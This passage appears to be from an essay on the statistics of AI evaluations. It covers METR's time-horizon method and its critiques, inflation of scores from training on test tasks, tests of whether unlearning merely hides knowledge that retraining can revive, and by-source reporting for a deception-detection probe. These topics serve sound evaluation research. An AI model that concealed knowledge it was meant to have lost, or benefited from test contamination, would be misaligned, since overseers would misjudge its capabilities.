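Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They gave software tasks to skilled people and to AI agents, recorded how long the successful people took, and fitted a curve for each agent:

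$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon* $h$ is the human time at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Nobody fits the agents to these tasks, so there is no train/test split to inflate the score. An agent's earlier training on the tasks or closely related ones could still inflate it.

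METR sorts its tasks into families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. Kwa and colleagues weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks has four times the influence of a family of one, instead of 16 times. They compute error bars from 10,000 bootstrap samples, each of which draws families with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then runs of each chosen task.

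In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. These are some of the horizons before and after, in minutes, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Older suite | Newer suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The intervals narrowed for the strongest models because METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the others.

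Stronger models soon widened the intervals again. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update adds much longer tasks and puts the horizons of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, with horizon length doubling every 3.6 months.

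The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon because, as Kwa and colleagues explain, many errors affect all models together. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days since 2019, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. If the sampled tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long. When all the horizons are too long by the same factor, the points on a logarithmic chart move up by the same distance and the slope doesn't change. So inflation that doubled every model's horizon would not change the doubling time.

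Inflation changes the measured growth rate only if its factor differs between older and newer models. Suppose the horizon appears to double every 131 days for two years, or 5.6 times. If the newest model's horizon were inflated by a factor of two and the oldest model's were accurate, the true number of doublings would be 4.6, or one every 160 days. Progress would be slower than it appeared but still very fast. For the true doubling time to be a full year, the newest model's horizon would have to be inflated by a factor of about 12.

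METR's two task suites show that errors in its data are not completely shared. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the older suite and 59 times on the newer one. Across all models since 2023, the estimated doubling time was 165 days (interval 129 to 211) on the older suite and 131 days (107 to 161) on the newer one. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and the two estimates also use slightly different sets of models. Changing a minority of the tasks can therefore change the estimated pace by about a quarter.

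In a later note on modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that removing the family weights changed the horizons by less than 10%, while the selection of tasks often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. When METR tested these curves by leaving out one family at a time, those that shared one slope across all models predicted the missing families best.

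The note also contains a rough check for inflation from earlier training. About 15% of the tasks are public. Excluding them changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but lowered Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Most of the drop came from a few difficult machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time and its predecessor 0–50%. METR suspects that the drop reflects both Opus 4.6's real strength in that kind of task and noise from having so few long tasks.

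If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above eight hours, Opus 4.6 would exceed that threshold on the full suite but not on the private tasks. For the trend, a 40% reduction in the newest horizon removes about three quarters of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time in the two-year example from 131 to about 151 days.

Kwa and colleagues found a larger discrepancy on SWE-bench Verified, whose repositories are familiar to most models. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. They suggest that SWE-bench's time estimates may be too short for its easier problems. Growing familiarity with the repositories could also have contributed. But to explain the whole difference over a year, familiarity would have had to inflate the newest model's horizon by about six times as much as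 the oldest model's, so it is unlikely to be the only cause.

#### Statistical critiques

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. They tested their statistical models with five-fold cross-validation that kept each of the 79 task families within a single fold, and they treated families as the units when computing confidence intervals. Like METR, they found that a shared slope predicted better than separate slopes.

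Nguyen and Fithian's main finding is that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The new curves mainly changed the horizons of older models, in the range of 2 to 15 minutes, and moved some outside METR's published intervals. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted a direct estimate of each system's ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the result, it was almost identical to METR's chart.

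Repeated runs on the same task were also strongly clustered. If runs were independent given the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Running an agent eight times on one task therefore provides much less information than running it once on eight tasks.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) uses this clustering to examine why success falls with task length. Zhao proves that METR's curves can't show that an agent's risk of failing per minute declines as a task goes on, although some analysts had drawn that conclusion from them. A mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve, because most of the remaining successes at long durations come from low-risk tasks.

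Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of an equally risky two-hour task succeeds. In METR's data, double successes were usually more common than this predicts, which is evidence against a declining risk. However, runs launched together may succeed or fail together because they share computing infrastructure. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches, and resampled task families to obtain the intervals.

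Under Zhao's assumptions, the comparison across batches rejected a constant or declining risk for all five of the strongest models in the older data and for three of five in the newer data. In a separate analysis of all pairs of runs, the result disappeared for all ten of the strongest newer models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The evidence is too fragile to show that the risk rises during a task, but it doesn't support the claim that the risk falls either. The measured doubling time doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

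### Tests of unlearning

Shared sources can also make a safety method look worse than it is. Developers sometimes use *unlearning* to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but the model may stop answering questions about the removed facts while still storing them. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested for this by retraining models on some of the removed facts and asking about others. If the model can answer again, the retraining has probably revived stored knowledge, since it didn't include those facts.

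This reasoning fails if the retraining facts give away some of the test answers. Suppose a model answers 60% of the test questions correctly after retraining. A third of the questions reword a retraining fact or follow from one, and the model gets 90% of those right. It gets 45% of the others right. The overall figure is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 90\% + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 45\% = 60\%$$

Only the 45% can be evidence of stored knowledge. If the developer had set a limit of 50%, score inflation from the shared facts would have made an acceptable method fail, so the inflation here leads to too much caution rather than too little.

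The remedy is to group by fact, keeping every rewording of a fact and everything that follows from it on one side of the split. Grouping by subject could be too strict, because retraining on chemistry might revive other chemistry knowledge but not history, so a test on history could miss knowledge an attacker could recover. A useful control is to give the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts. Any rise in that model's test score must come from what the retraining taught it, not from revived knowledge.

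### Reporting results by source

Readers often can't tell from a single pooled score how fragile a conclusion is. Bajwa and Poesio's logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.722 on all the new deception data, but this combines 0.974 on the 54 examples that resemble its training data with 0.706 on the 742 that don't. A developer who tested only on the smaller set could have concluded that the probe was nearly perfect. With separate results, readers can judge which set is closer to the intended use.

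The way developers prepare an evaluation also matters. METR first uses a small development set to choose the software that connects the model to its tools and to fix spurious failures, then measures the agent's performance on a larger test set. Separating the sets fully protects the result from this tuning only if no task family appears in both.

Developers can publish results by source while keeping the test private. METR keeps most of its tasks private but releases the outcome of each run, along with the task's family and the time it takes humans. That was enough for Nguyen and Fithian to group their cross-validation by family, and for Zhao to resample whole families. A laboratory with a confidential test of dangerous capabilities could do the same by replacing each source's name with a code. Outside researchers could then calculate clustered error bars and check whether one source accounts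 for most of the result. To check for inflation, they would also need to know which sources the developer had used in training.
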